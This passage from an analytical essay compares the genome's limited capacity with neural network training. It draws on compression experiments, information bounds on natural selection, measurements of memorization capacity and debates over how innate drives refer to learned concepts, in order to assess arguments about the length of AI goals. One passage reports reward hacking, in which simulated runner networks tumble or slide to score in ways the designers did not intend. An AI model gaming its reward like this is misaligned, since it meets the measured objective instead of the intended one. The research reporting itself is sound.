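low, where E₀ is the large network's error before it has had any training of its own, H is the amount of information in the small network, and γ sets how much size counts against accuracy. In practice, Shuvaev and colleagues chose a size for the small network and then reduced the error as far as they could.

Their first task was to recognise handwritten digits from the standard MNIST collection. The large network had 784 inputs (one for each pixel), a middle layer of 800 units and 10 outputs, with 636,010 parameters in all. In each cycle, they trained it briefly on 10,000 images and then trained the small network to reproduce the resulting weights. The small network's imperfect copy became the large network's starting point for the next cycle. After 500 cycles, they tested the generated network on new images without further training.

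When a small network of 1,973 parameters generated the weights of the full network, a 322-fold compression, the full network was right 94% of the time. Guessing would give 10%, and ordinary training of the full network gives 98%. With only 613 parameters, a 1,038-fold compression, accuracy was still 79%. As a control, Shuvaev and colleagues shuffled the generated weights, which kept the same mixture of strong and weak connections but moved them to the wrong places. Accuracy fell to 10%, so the small network had captured the arrangement of the weights. The shuffled network still learned markedly faster when trained afterwards, which suggests that a good mixture of weights helps learning even when the arrangement is useless.

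The method also worked on harder tasks. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories, such as cats and airplanes. The large network for this task had nine layers and about 1.4 million weights. At 92-fold compression, the generated network reached 76% accuracy before training, compared with 89% for the fully trained network. In the video game BeamRider, a network learns from its score. A generated network played almost as well as a trained one at 492-fold compression, and performance remained excellent up to about 3,500-fold.

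These ratios leave out some information that the researchers supplied. The labels for the digit task encode each pixel's position so that neighbouring rows or columns differ by a single digit, so the small network did not have to learn which pixels are adjacent. Shuvaev and colleagues also fixed the number and arrangement of the layers in advance. A real genome would have to specify the equivalent of both.

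Barabási and colleagues generated the weights with their matching formula instead of a small network, and trained the formula's tables, X and O, rather than the weights themselves. For a network that links 784 pixels directly to 10 outputs, five genes gave just over 80% accuracy with half as many parameters as the network had weights. Matching the 93% that ordinary training achieves took nine genes and 90% as many parameters as weights. They then placed the neurons on a grid and let each gene's expression fade with distance from a centre, similar to how a chemical signal fades across an embryo. This meant that three numbers could describe a gene's expression across a layer of any size. This version passed 80% accuracy with less than 2% as many parameters as weights, and approached 93% with about 10%.

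On a larger network with a middle layer, the spatial version exceeded 80% accuracy at roughly 4,000-fold compression, while Shuvaev and colleagues had reached 79% at 1,038-fold. But a plain mathematical method that builds the weights by combining random patterns did about as well as the spatial version on this network. Much of the compression is therefore possible because the task is easy, not because the method imitates development. Shuvaev and colleagues note that engineers can often delete 90% of a trained network's weights with little loss.

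The results of Barabási and colleagues also show that compression ratios can be misleading. Their smaller network needed 784 parameters, or 10% of the number of weights. In the larger network, about 620 parameters, or 0.1% of the number of weights, were enough for more than 90% accuracy. The compression ratio rose a hundredfold mainly because the larger network had about 80 times as many weights, while the number of parameters needed stayed similar. Repetitive wiring may likewise inflate the ratio between a human brain's connections and its genome.

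Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, tested the method on memory. A reservoir is a network in which only the output connections learn. Theirs received a stream of ones and zeros and had to report whether the last n digits contained an odd or even number of ones, for every n up to some limit N. A second task required it to compare the latest digit with earlier digits. They first trained a module of 20 to 80 neurons to handle n = 2. Whenever accuracy passed 98%, they added a copy of the module for the next length. The wiring inside the copies stayed fixed, so only the output connections and the links from each module to the next could change.

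They compared two ways of setting those links, with eight runs for each method and module size. The first trained every link directly, which takes about 243,000 weights for N = 40 and modules of 80 neurons, and more as N grows. The second generated the links from a network with three layers of 16 units, whose size hardly changes as N increases. Both methods solved the tasks. The generated links were similar across modules, with an average correlation between 0.67 and 0.90, while the directly trained links were almost uncorrelated, at 0.05 to 0.14. With few parameters available, training produced a repeated circuit, as biologists think evolution did in the cortex. However, the small networks were more sensitive to their random starting weights, and some took much longer to begin learning.

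All three groups used gradient descent for the outer loop as well as the inner one. Shuvaev and colleagues did so for efficiency, and they acknowledge that their procedure is also biologically unrealistic because it copies what the large network has learned back into the genome, which is Lamarckian inheritance (the inheritance of acquired traits). Real evolution can produce a similar result more slowly through the Baldwin effect. If animals that learn a skill quickly leave more offspring, selection will favour genes that make the skill easier to learn, until it needs hardly any learning. Because the compression experiments used gradient descent instead of natural selection, they test whether a short set of rules can specify a capable network, but not whether natural selection could find those rules.

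The only selection in the study by Shuvaev and colleagues is a separate simulation. An individual's chance of surviving each time step in it is

1 − α(1 − c),

where c is the share of answers it gets right and α is how much the task matters for survival. If α is 0.1, an individual that is right 94% of the time has a 0.6% chance of dying in each step, while one that guesses among ten answers has a 9% chance. Individuals with high innate ability took over the population within several dozen generations, which is no surprise given the assumption that early mistakes kill. Shuvaev and colleagues add that their model does not explain why many mammals are helpless for so long after birth.

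### Selection on wiring rules

Granier and colleagues did use selection. They point out that it is hard to compute how a change in a wiring rule would alter a network's eventual performance, because the calculation has to go back through development. Selection avoids this problem because it only requires comparing finished networks. In their experiment, a genome specified how two types of neuron connect, within layers and between them, using two types of connection. Each generation consisted of 32 small networks with different genomes, which learned a simple classification task from 10,000 examples. The best genome survived into the next generation, and random mutations produced new ones.

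This search found a circuit that carries out backpropagation, the procedure that gradient descent uses to work out how much each weight contributes to the error. A larger network with the same wiring, trained on a million examples, reached 96% accuracy, about the same as a conventional network. So selection on wiring rules can produce a method of learning without specifying anything about the task. But much of the design was supplied in advance. Granier and colleagues took the neurons and connections from a backpropagation circuit they had already designed, and they fixed the order of the layers and the timing of the signals. The search chose only which type connects to which.

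Stuy and Weddington (2026), in *L-System Genetic Encoding for Scalable Neural Network Evolution*, compared two types of genome under the same kind of selection. One listed every connection of a neural network in a table. The other encoded the wiring with an L-system, a set of rules that replace symbols with longer strings of symbols. The biologist Aristid Lindenmayer invented L-systems in 1968 to describe growing plants. The networks moved through a simulated landscape of open ground and barriers, and the ones that found the most food reproduced. Networks could also learn during their lives by strengthening connections between neurons that were active together.

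After 1,000 generations, the best networks grown from rules had collected an average of 3,802 items of food, against 1,388 for networks specified directly. Each method had eight runs, and in half of the direct runs the population never performed competitively. Another set of runs started with networks grown from rules and then evolved them as tables. Stuy and Weddington conclude from these later runs that the rules had helped mainly by giving mutation and recombination something better to work on, much less by providing good starting networks. The study is a small preprint that tested one kind of task, but it is evidence that indirect encoding can help selection as well as limit it.

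### Whether a narrow genome gives more general solutions

Zador's claim that a small genome favours generic rules draws on the statistical idea of regularization. Most people would continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A formula with five adjustable numbers can fit those four points exactly and then give 42, or any other number, as the next value. A straight line has only two adjustable numbers, and the line that fits the points gives 10. A regularizer is anything that steers learning away from needlessly complicated solutions, such as the five-number formula, that fit the examples but fail on new cases. Zador proposes that the genome's limited capacity does this for brains.

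Shuvaev and colleagues therefore expected compression to extract features useful for related tasks. To test this, they generated a network from the genome for handwritten digits and trained it on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures in the same format. It learned somewhat more slowly than a network with random initial weights, as though it first had to unlearn the digits. They suspected both tasks were too simple to require general knowledge of images.

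Photographs gave a better result. Shuvaev and colleagues took the network for CIFAR-10 and trained it to read house numbers in street photographs. Training from random weights took about 20 passes through the data. Copying all the weights from the CIFAR-10 network cut this to one pass, and generating them from the compressed genome worked equally well with 92 times fewer parameters. When only the first layer was transferred, the compressed version reached 50% accuracy after 3.2 passes, compared with 4.8 for the directly copied layer. Transferring only the last two layers made learning slower than starting from random weights. Early layers tend to detect features that many images share, while late layers are specific to the original categories. Compression seems to have preserved both kinds of layer, so whether it helped depended on which layers the new task could use.

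Compression also did not make networks better learners in general. The genome gave the compressed photograph network a higher starting accuracy, but from there the network improved along the same curve as an ordinary network that had reached the same accuracy.

The most striking evidence for Zador's claim comes from HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner rewarded for moving forward and penalized for using force. Ordinary networks often scored well in ways the designers did not intend, such as tumbling or sliding on their backs, which researchers call reward hacking. Networks generated from a genome about a fifth of their size ran normally. When Shuvaev and colleagues raised gravity by 50%, these compressed networks did badly at first but recovered within several hundred trials. The ordinary networks learned much more slowly because their tricks no longer worked. These results come from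 very few training runs and one simulated body. They also concern only how networks earn a reward the researchers set, so they don't test whether a small genome would give a system simpler goals.

Hamidi and colleagues tested another kind of generality, resistance to damage. When they added random noise to the links between modules, networks with generated links stayed more accurate if the modules had fewer than 60 neurons. In larger modules, both kinds of network were robust. The noise had the same absolute size for both, although they note that the two methods produce weights of different scale. If the generated weights were larger, the same noise would have disturbed them proportionally less, so compression may not be the only reason those networks stayed more accurate.

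Stuy and Weddington tested their evolved networks in a new maze. The networks grown from rules collected 2,455 items, about 65% of their total in the original landscape. The directly specified networks collected 422, or 30% of theirs. But half of the direct populations had never learned to forage well, so it is hard to separate poor generalisation from poor training.

Barabási and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether a compressed genome can prepare a network to learn, using handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. Each network was given one example each of five unfamiliar characters, trained for two steps, and then tested on new examples of them. The outer loop adjusted the wiring rules so that the networks they generated would do well after this brief training. Networks generated by rules with a tenth as many parameters as the network had weights scored 90.5%, compared with 89.5%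 for a network whose starting weights were set directly by gradient descent. The score was 89.3% at 25-fold compression and 83.2% at 1,000-fold, using the spatial version. Unlike the compressed networks, the directly trained network got worse if training continued past its best point.

This experiment differs from the failed transfer to clothing in what the outer loop rewarded. Shuvaev and colleagues compressed a solution to one task, and shortening the description of a digit reader doesn't make it more general. Barabási and colleagues selected for quick learning across many sets of characters, which made general features useful from the start. Evolution is closer to the second case, to the extent that genes have to work in generations that face different conditions. But the uncompressed network had the same varied training and finished only one percentage point behind the best compressed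 one. Most of the compressed network's ability to handle new characters must therefore have come from the variety of tasks. Compression improved accuracy a little when it was mild and reduced it when it was severe.

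## What in network training corresponds to the genome

Shuvaev and colleagues had to build a bottleneck into their networks because ordinary training does not include one. Whether ordinary training resembles evolution in the respects that matter therefore depends on what, if anything, corresponds to the genome in such training. Three answers are common, and each implies a different size limit.

### Three candidates

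The genome could correspond to everything engineers write before training starts: the training program, the architecture (the arrangement of a network's layers and connections) and the specification of the reward. The weights would then correspond to a brain's synapses, a training run to a lifetime, and gradient descent to learning. Evolution would correspond to the engineers' practice of keeping the designs that work and dropping the rest.

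A genome of this kind is small. A bare program for training a language model fits in a few hundred lines, and even a large company's training code takes up far less space than the weights it produces. But the size of the code doesn't cap the weights. In principle, anyone who reruns the same code on the same data with the same random numbers gets the same weights, so

K(weights) ≤ K(code) + K(data) + K(random numbers) + a constant.

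A language model trains on trillions of words, which raises this limit so far that the length of the code hardly matters. The code's small size restricts only what engineers write into it directly, and they can get around even that restriction, for example by using a second trained network to compute the reward.

This answer keeps the precedent for short instructions producing a mind with a large world model. It gives no reason to expect short goals in the finished network, because the weights correspond to an adult brain, including its learned values. It also leaves out much of what genomes do. An oldfield mouse digs its species' burrow without ever having seen one, whereas a new network has random weights and can do nothing useful.

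Alternatively, the genome could correspond to the weights. When people use a language model, its weights normally stay fixed, and it works from its context window, the text it can take into account at one time. It can learn an invented word from that text and use it correctly, but it doesn't retain the word after the conversation ends, much as a mouse's learning dies with the mouse. On this reading, gradient descent corresponds to evolution and one context window corresponds to a lifetime.

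If the weights correspond to the genome, their size sets a hard but very loose cap on what a model can inherit. The balance between inherited and acquired information also changes. A context window of a million tokens (the word fragments that language models read) holds about 4 MB of English, which is tiny beside the terabytes of a large model's weights. By contrast, Landauer's estimate of an adult's memory, one of the lowest, was still a sixth of the genome's capacity. Most of a language model's world model is also in its weights, including facts that no animal inherits, such as the name of France's capital. The argument about human drives relies on innate instructions having to fit into DNA while knowledge accumulates elsewhere, but if the weights are the genome, goals and knowledge share one enormous store.

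Zador's phrase "supervised evolution" suggests a third answer, in which training does the work of both evolution and individual learning. Gradient descent changes the same weights by the same rule whether it is storing a fact or forming something like an instinct. A network keeps whatever training writes to its weights, whereas evolution cannot copy the synapses an animal has formed into its offspring's DNA. On this view, the genomic bottleneck has no counterpart in network training, because nothing limits how much information passes from one process to the other. Khan and Venkatesan (2024), in *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence*, take from Zador the idea that built-in structure may help AI systems for which training data are scarce, but this is not the situation of language models that learn from trillions of words.

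Each answer captures some similarity, and no experiment could show that one is the correct analogy. But for the length of an AI's goals, the relevant store is the one that training writes to, which is the weights under all three answers. None of the three limits the weights to anything near 750 MB.

### What the weights can hold

Kimi K2, a language model that the company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, has about a trillion parameters. At 16 bits each, they would take up

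10¹² × 16 bits = 1.6 × 10¹³ bits = 2 TB,

or about 2,700 times the capacity of one copy of the human genome. This compares two capacities, however, and a network may contain much less than its file size suggests, just as a genome may.

To measure what a network can store, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small language models on random text. Each sequence consisted of 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so that a token carried log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits and a sequence carried 704. Random text has no patterns, so a model can predict a sequence well only if it has memorized it. A standard compression method can use the model's predictions to shorten the data, and better predictions give a shorter file. For N sequences, the amount memorized is

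704N − (length of the compressed data in bits).

Morris and colleagues increased N until this amount stopped rising. A model with 6.86 million parameters levelled off at 25 million bits, or about 36,000 complete sequences. The average across 16 model sizes was 3.51 bits per parameter, and they summarise their results as roughly 3.6. Doubling the precision from 16 to 32 bits raised the average to only 3.83, so most of the extra digits stored nothing the test could detect.

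They describe their figure as a lower bound, because gradient descent may miss a better way to store the data. The figure also comes from models with at most 20 million parameters, so applying it to a model with a trillion means extrapolating by a factor of 50,000. They found some indirect support at intermediate sizes by using the measured capacity to predict how well an outsider could tell whether a text had been in a model's training data. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the predicted scores under three conditions were 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95, and the observed scores were 0.55, 0.71 and 0.96.

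Other tests give lower figures. According to *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), Allen-Zhu and Li found about 2 bits per parameter using invented facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) adapted the method of Morris and colleagues to random labels, where a model must learn an arbitrary answer for each example, and measured 0.78 bits per parameter.

| Basis of the estimate | Bits per parameter | Total for 10¹² parameters | Multiple of 750 MB |
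|---|---|---|---|
| File size at 16-bit precision | 16 | 2,000 GB | 2,667 |
| Random text (Morris and colleagues) | 3.6 | 450 GB | 600 |
| Invented facts (Allen-Zhu and Li) | 2 | 250 GB | 333 |
| Random labels (*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*) | 0.78 | 98 GB | 131 |

The last three rows compare a network's measured capacity with the genome's raw capacity, which favours the genome. If only a tenth of the genome is functional, the multiples are ten times larger. Even by the lowest figure, a trillion-parameter network has more than a hundred times the capacity of a human genome.

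### Bits per generation

Evolution also accumulates information slowly. Suppose that only a fraction f of each generation's offspring survives to reproduce. If a genetic variant is present in a share x of the newborns, it can be present in at most x/f of the survivors, and only if every carrier survives. Its share can therefore grow at most 1/f-fold. Counted in doublings, selection contributes no more than

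log₂(1/f) bits per generation.

Yudkowsky's essay *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* gives the example of two parents who have 16 children, two of whom survive. Here f is 1/8 and the limit is 3 bits per generation. For mammals, he estimates a limit of about 1 bit per generation for all the genes in the population combined. At that rate, a variant that starts in one of 1,024 animals needs at least ten generations to spread to all of them.

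Yudkowsky then tried to calculate how much information natural selection could protect from copying errors. He assumed one error per hundred million DNA letters per generation, and one death to remove each harmful error. With 1 bit of selection, this gave a limit of about a hundred million meaningful letters, or 25 MB. But his simulation of a sexually reproducing population did not match this limit. A second program by Wei Dai suggested that the limit grows with the inverse square of the error rate, which would allow the entire human genome to be meaningful. Yudkowsky withdrew the 25 MB figure. He kept the estimate of about 1 bit per generation because species do not appear to gain thousands of bits at a time.

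The simple argument leaves out recombination, the shuffling of two parents' genes. *On Non-Random Mating, Adaptive Evolution, and Information Theory* credits David MacKay with showing that recombination lets selection gather information faster than in a species that reproduces asexually. Suppose that 10,000 genes each have a good and a bad version, that every good version adds the same amount to fitness, and that half of all copies start out good. Individuals carry 5,000 good versions on average, with a standard deviation of 50. If the better half of the population reproduces, the parents average about 5,040. Shuffling their genes produces new combinations, some better than either parent's, so selection can make a similar gain in the next generation.

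In a large population, nearly all the copies would be good after roughly 200 generations. Selection would have settled 10,000 two-way choices, an average of about 50 bits per generation, even though only half the population failed to reproduce each time. Without recombination, selection could only have spread the best existing genomes, plus an occasional helpful mutation. MacKay found that, in general, the rate grows with √G, where G is the genome's size in bits. For 6 billion bits, that would be around 77,000 bits per generation. The result assumes that each gene adds a fixed amount to fitness, and critics object that the effects of genes in living things do not combine so simply.

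A more general limit comes from Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*. They define genetic information by comparing two probability distributions, one for how a population would evolve with selection (ψ) and one for how it would evolve by chance alone (φ). The information in an outcome U is

D(U) = Σ ψ(u) log₂[ψ(u)/φ(u)],

summed over the possible values u. If selection completely determines n letters of DNA, D is 2n bits, in line with the usual count of two bits per letter. The definition also covers cases where selection only makes one letter somewhat more likely than another. Hledík and colleagues prove that the information gained in one generation, at the level of the population, is at most

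k × N × C,

where N is the population size, k is 1 for asexual and 2 for sexual reproduction, and C measures how unequally the members of the population reproduce. If genes alone decide which half of the population reproduces, C is 1 bit, the same as Yudkowsky's limit for mammals. The new bound is larger by a factor of kN. For a sexual population of 10,000 it comes to 20,000 bits.

Populations get near this bound only when selection on each gene is weak. In the opposite case, only the carriers of a single new variant reproduce, and the variant takes over in one generation. Selection then gains just one bit for each bit of C, because much of its force goes into making the variant spread faster, in addition to making it more likely to take over. Earlier calculations arrived at stricter limits because they ignored chance.

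In a hypothetical case that Hledík and colleagues give, C is only 0.03 and a sexual population of 10,000 could gain 600 bits per generation. Over a million generations that is 6 × 10⁸ bits, a tenth of the human genome's capacity. They think it unlikely that this happened, because some selection was probably strong and changing conditions could have reversed earlier gains. So the "handful" of bits per generation that Yudkowsky and Soares mention in If Anyone Builds It may be close to the actual rate, but it is far below the limit that Hledík and colleagues proved.

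Maintaining information also requires a lower C when selection on each gene is weak. Hledík and colleagues simulated 40 individuals with 1,000 genes, where the better version of each gene raised fitness by 1%. The population maintained 88 bits with C at 0.0012 bits per generation. That is 0.088 bits per gene, about as much as a two-way choice carries when the better option turns up two-thirds of the time. Without recombination, the population maintained less information at the same C.

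Under strong selection, a population can maintain about 0.7/μ bits per unit of C, where μ is the mutation rate. Under weak selection with recombination, this rises to as much as N/μ. In typical populations N/μ is much larger than the genome, so Hledík and colleagues infer that the genome's size or other factors are more likely to set the limit. They add that nobody can yet apply these results to a particular species with confidence. If they are right, mutation is not what stops the human genome from being full of useful instructions.

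### Bits per training step

A gradient step computes a separate correction for every weight. To find these corrections by trial and error, a search would have to change each of a trillion weights in turn and measure the result. Like gradient descent, selection tends to move a population's average in the direction that improves fitness fastest, provided mutations are small and the measure of success stays fixed. But each generation gives only a noisy estimate of that direction, drawn from a limited number of births and deaths.

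Each training step computes the new weights from the old weights and the latest batch of data, so it can add no more information than the batch contains, even if it changes a trillion weights. If a trillion-parameter model fills its estimated capacity of 3.6 × 10¹² bits over a million steps, it stores an average of 3.6 million bits per step. That is 180 times the proven limit for a sexual population of 10,000 in which half fail to reproduce, 6,000 times the hypothetical rate of 600 bits, and 3.6 million times Yudkowsky's single bit.

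Yudkowsky and Soares claim that gradient descent learns much more from a thousand batches than natural selection writes into genes in a thousand generations. They are right on these figures, whichever estimate of evolution's speed we use. They also say selection has an advantage because it can try different ways for genes to build an organism, while gradient descent only adjusts numbers within an architecture that engineers have fixed.

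### Limits that networks do face

Even a very large network can be small compared with its data. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, its capacity is 29 billion bits, or about one five-hundredth of a bit per token. The model can't memorize more than a small part of that text, and to predict the rest it has to store patterns that many passages share.

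Morris and colleagues observed this change when they repeated their experiment with ordinary text. Models memorized small datasets. As the amount of text approached a model's capacity, its predictions on new text got worse, and once the text exceeded that capacity, its predictions improved rapidly. With the largest datasets, models could complete passages from their training data word for word about as often as passages they had never seen. Morris and colleagues suggest, as one theory, that a model without room to store examples separately has to share information between them. Limited storage can therefore push a network towards general solutions, as Zador proposes the genome's limited capacity does for brains.

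Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that Llama 3.1 405B, a language model from 2024, is mostly a vast collection of shallow memorized patterns of behaviour that overlap and work together. They call this a wild guess and say that the models of 2025 are harder to describe as shallow. The experiments make it unlikely that such a model consists mainly of memorized passages. But a crowded network would keep a way of responding that recurs in thousands of texts, so their guess could still be right about patterns of that kind.

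In a network, crowding also puts little pressure on any single goal. Suppose that specifying a goal took a million bits. That would fill a sixtieth of the genome's wiring code, using Yudkowsky's figure of 7.5 MB, but less than a three-millionth of a network that can store 3.6 × 10¹² bits. This is a large share of the genome's space for one goal, whereas the network would give up only about three in every ten million facts it might otherwise have stored.

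Fine-tuning suggests a much smaller number. Engineers often adapt a trained model without changing its original weights, by training a small addition called a low-rank adapter (LoRA). Take a table of weights W with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, or 67 million numbers. The adapted network uses

W + BA,

where B is a table with 8,192 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 8,192 columns. Training sets only the 131,072 numbers in B and A, which is 0.2% as many as in W. Researchers can go further and allow the weights to move only along d randomly chosen directions. The smallest d that gives nearly the full benefit of fine-tuning is the task's intrinsic dimension. For simple tasks, such as judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, it can be a few hundred in a model with hundreds of millions of weights.

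An adapter can still store a lot for its size. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) trained adapters on the same kind of 704-bit random sequences and found a capacity of 2.00 bits per parameter on Qwen2.5-1.5B. This is a lower bound, partly because training was short and partly because the test did not count sequences that the adapter had only partly learned. On a smaller model, the measured capacity was zero for the largest dataset. The adapter had learned what random text is like in general but had not memorized any particular sequence. Before training, encoding a random sequence with that model took 1,068 bits, more than the 704 it contains, because the model's predictions were fitted to ordinary text. Training reduced this to about 840 bits for sequences the model had never seen.

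An adapter's capacity and the number of directions a task needs (its intrinsic dimension) are separate quantities, and neither measures the size of the finished network's goals. Intrinsic dimension measures something close to K(new weights | old weights), the extra information needed to specify the new weights to someone who already has the pretrained network. It can be low because pretraining has already supplied the necessary concepts, just as two people with the same word list can communicate "elephant" in 16 bits. A low intrinsic dimension also shows only that a small change would be enough. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every weight and need not find the smallest change that works.

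Compressing a complete network is harder. Morris and colleagues cite findings that language models remain useful at fewer than 2 bits per parameter, which would bring a trillion parameters below 250 GB. Shuvaev and colleagues noted that engineers can also delete 90% of the weights in many networks with little loss. If both methods worked together on a trillion-parameter model, which is an optimistic assumption, the remaining 10¹¹ weights would take 25 GB at 2 bits each. Recording which weights were kept would take about 0.47 bits per original weight, or another 59 GB. The total of 84 GB is still 112 times the size of the human genome.

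Much greater compression is possible for some tasks, such as the 3,500-fold reduction that Shuvaev and colleagues achieved on a video game. A network that stores many unrelated facts cannot shrink nearly as far, since knowing one fact does not help reconstruct another. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that memorizing every fact in Wikidata, a large public database, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data. If knowledge takes up most of a network's space, that would support the claim that an AI's goals are short compared with its knowledge, but for reasons unrelated to a genome.

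### A cap and a preference

Shuvaev and colleagues wrote down a penalty on size, but in practice they fixed the size of their small network in advance. A penalty and a fixed size may sound like two versions of the same constraint, but they have different consequences. A simplicity bias can be modelled as a penalty, with training tending to lower the total

E + λK,

where E is the error over all the training data in bits, K is the length of the solution in bits, and λ sets how strongly length counts. If λ is 1, a pattern that takes a million bits to store is worth having once it has reduced the error by a million bits. If it saves a thousandth of a bit per token, that takes a billion tokens, a small fraction of the 15 trillion that some developers use. Under a fixed size of 1,973 parameters, the small network that Shuvaev and colleagues used for handwritten digits, the same pattern would not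 fit however much data favoured it.

Whatever our ancestors' surroundings rewarded, anything the human genome specifies about drives takes up at most 750 MB, and we can know this without understanding the drives. Simplicity bias, a preference for short solutions, sets no such limit, because training can still select a longer goal if it scores sufficiently better. Predicting the outcome requires knowing what the training rewarded, how strong the bias was and how much the competing goals differed in length. Carlsmith's estimate that most goals differ by at most 50 parameters suggests that the difference in length is often tiny.

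It is also uncertain how to measure length in a network. A genome's length can be counted in bases, but a network's simplicity bias depends on what is short for that network, given its architecture and what it has already learned. A goal that takes a page to explain in English may need only a brief reference to a concept in the weights, while something that seems simple to people might have no compact form in the network.

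Yudkowsky and Soares describe gradient descent as biased towards solutions that are simpler and easier to converge on, but a short solution can also be hard to learn. Suppose a network receives 50 random ones and zeros and must report whether 25 secret positions contain an odd number of ones. Fifty bits are enough to list the positions. But a guess with 24 of them right is no more accurate than chance, so gradient descent has almost no information about how to adjust the network. It may never find this very short solution, though it readily finds much longer solutions to problems where partial success lowers the error.

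Selection probably favoured short genetic descriptions even within the genome's size limit. Hledík (2024), in *Genetic information and biological optimization*, studied the DNA that controls when genes are active and found that selection favours arrangements that need less information for the same fitness, because arrangements that tolerate more variation in the DNA are easier to maintain against mutation. If similar pressures affected the circuits for innate drives, the genetic descriptions of those drives may be shorter than the size limit required. Human drives would then be weak evidence about what the limit does by itself, and removing it would not necessarily produce a mind whose goals take a long description.

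## What innate drives can refer to

Besides the genome's limited size, another obstacle to encoding a drive is that the drive has to respond to something in particular, and DNA lays down the drive's circuits before the brain has learned what most things are. "Fear death" takes ten bytes in English, but no part of a newborn's brain represents death, and the genome doesn't record where such a part will form. More DNA would not help by itself, as long as the brain learns its concepts from experience.

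Alex Turner's 2022 argument that the genome hardcodes only fairly simple machinery rests on this problem. He imagines an AI whose makers want it to value trees. They expect it to learn a concept of a tree much like ours during training. Before training, though, they can't write a program that looks inside the network and counts the trees the AI believes exist, because they don't know which units will carry the concept or in what form. Turner thinks the same problem applies to the genome and the brain, and he argues roughly as follows.

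1. A brain learns abstract concepts such as death, family and status from experience.
2. The neurons that come to represent such a concept differ from person to person, and nothing in the genome predicts which they will be.
3. A circuit that forms before the learning can attach only to neurons whose place and function are predictable.
4. DNA therefore cannot specify a circuit that becomes active when someone thinks about death, and only then, and makes the thought frightening.
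5. The same is true of most abstract concepts, so the values and biases that involve them must come from simpler innate machinery combined with learning.

The argument doesn't apply to sensory features. The cells that carry signals out of the eye are in a predictable place, so DNA could wire them to a detector for cute faces and connect that detector to reward.

Steven Byrnes defends the claim about unpredictable neurons with the same example, the concept of death. Most people may store it in the same part of the temporal lobe, perhaps to within a millimetre, but they are unlikely to use the same individual neurons. He adds that small children have no such concept and that some cultures might have two.

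Turner argues against the idea that people care about each other because an innate circuit checks the place in the brain where the concept of a person usually forms. Such a circuit could work if concepts settled in the same place relative to one another, with detectors for edges in one area, shapes in the next and people further along. But people blind from birth develop very different functional areas, so their concept of a person probably forms somewhere else, where the circuit would miss it. They still care about others, so either no such circuit exists or it isn't an important reason why people care about each other. The argument doesn't rule out other mechanisms. Turner's probability that the genome has found another way to access learned concepts began below 4%, rose to 8% after a conversation with a colleague, and later fell to 3%.

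Turner sees three possibilities. It may be feasible to locate learned concepts in an unfamiliar mind, and evolution produced a way to do it. Evolution may have produced a method that AI developers cannot copy. Or the genome may be unable to refer directly to most of what people think about, which is the possibility Turner believes. In that case, people come to love their families although nothing in their DNA refers to the concept of a family, and he considers that important for anyone trying to give an AI particular values.

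### Crude detectors that train better ones

Jacob Cannell, who writes on AI and neuroscience, replied that the genome doesn't need to find the concept. A simple innate detector can respond to roughly the right things during an early period, and learning can then form the concept. He calls this proxy matching, and his clearest example is a newly hatched chick. An innate circuit responds to large moving things that stay nearby. In the first days of life these are nearly always the chick's parents, so the learning part of the brain builds a detailed model of those particular birds. The chick then follows its parents and ignores other large moving things. If a human is there instead during the first days, the chick attaches itself to the human, a mistake one would expect from a crude detector.

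Cannell explains incest avoidance in a similar way. No sense organ detects kinship, but the people a child grows up with are usually relatives, and familiarity in childhood seems to suppress later attraction. This suppression can fail between siblings who grow up apart. His extension of the idea to jealousy is much more speculative. Innate cues would first direct a person's desire toward someone, and further cues, such as smiles and eye contact, would then show that the desired person prefers a rival.

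Turner does not count imprinting against his argument, because the chick's circuit responds to something the eye can detect and does not have to reach a hidden concept. He finds every candidate cue for a thought like "this person is cheating me" implausible. The two men agree about how imprinting works, so their disagreement is about how abstract a concept the method can reach.

A detector for large moving things takes far fewer instructions than a detector for one's own mother, so proxy matching reduces how much the genome has to specify. But the simpler detector is enough only because, in a normal upbringing, the mother is there. An engineer who copied the circuit without the surroundings would get a different result.

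Proxies can also build on one another, so that a simple cue leads to a skill that would be hard to specify directly. An essay in Asterisk describes a model of infant vision by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman (2012) that starts with an innate cue for detecting when one thing sets another in motion. The model labels whatever starts the motion as a probable hand, and so learns what hands look like. Given an innate face detector and the assumption that eyes tend to look towards hands, it can then learn to tell where a person is looking. This skill helps a child attend to the same things as its parents.

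The AI researcher Jan Kulveit objects that Turner starts from the wrong inputs. Animals had elaborate systems for controlling hunger, injury and reproduction long before they had anything like a human cortex, and these systems still send signals about the state of the body to the rest of the brain. The hunger signal already summarizes a great deal of processing. Genes only need to make the newer parts of the brain treat "not hungry" as a target, and the brain can then learn that bread and restaurants help to reach it. A threatening stranger with a weapon sets off a bodily alarm, and the brain learns to predict the alarm, which ties the idea of an armed stranger to fear.

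Turner accepted that he should have discussed this older circuitry. He still wanted evidence that it gives the genome access to abstract concepts, and he could not see how bodily signals would make love of one's family easier to specify. Kulveit's point adds complex bodily states to the sights and smells that DNA can refer to. But in his account too, experience links the state to the concept.

Turner told another commenter that by "directly specified" he means DNA laying out a circuit that will eventually fire in the relevant situations. Nearly every sighted person has edge detectors in the visual cortex, but he classes these as learned because they develop from visual input, much as similar detectors do in artificial networks.

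The commenter still considered the term ill-defined, since with a free choice of code anything can specify anything, and proposed writing the brain as

b = f(g, e),

where g is the genome and e the environment, and writing h(b) for some property of the brain, such as how strongly its owner fears death. One can then ask how much g tells us about h(b), how much e tells us, and which of the two is easier to change in order to alter h(b).

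Turner's definition makes his claim clearer and narrower. Genes could reliably make almost everyone fear death without directly specifying that fear, as he defines it. His argument limits the form innate instructions can take but leaves open how strongly they influence what people want.

### The learning part and the steering part

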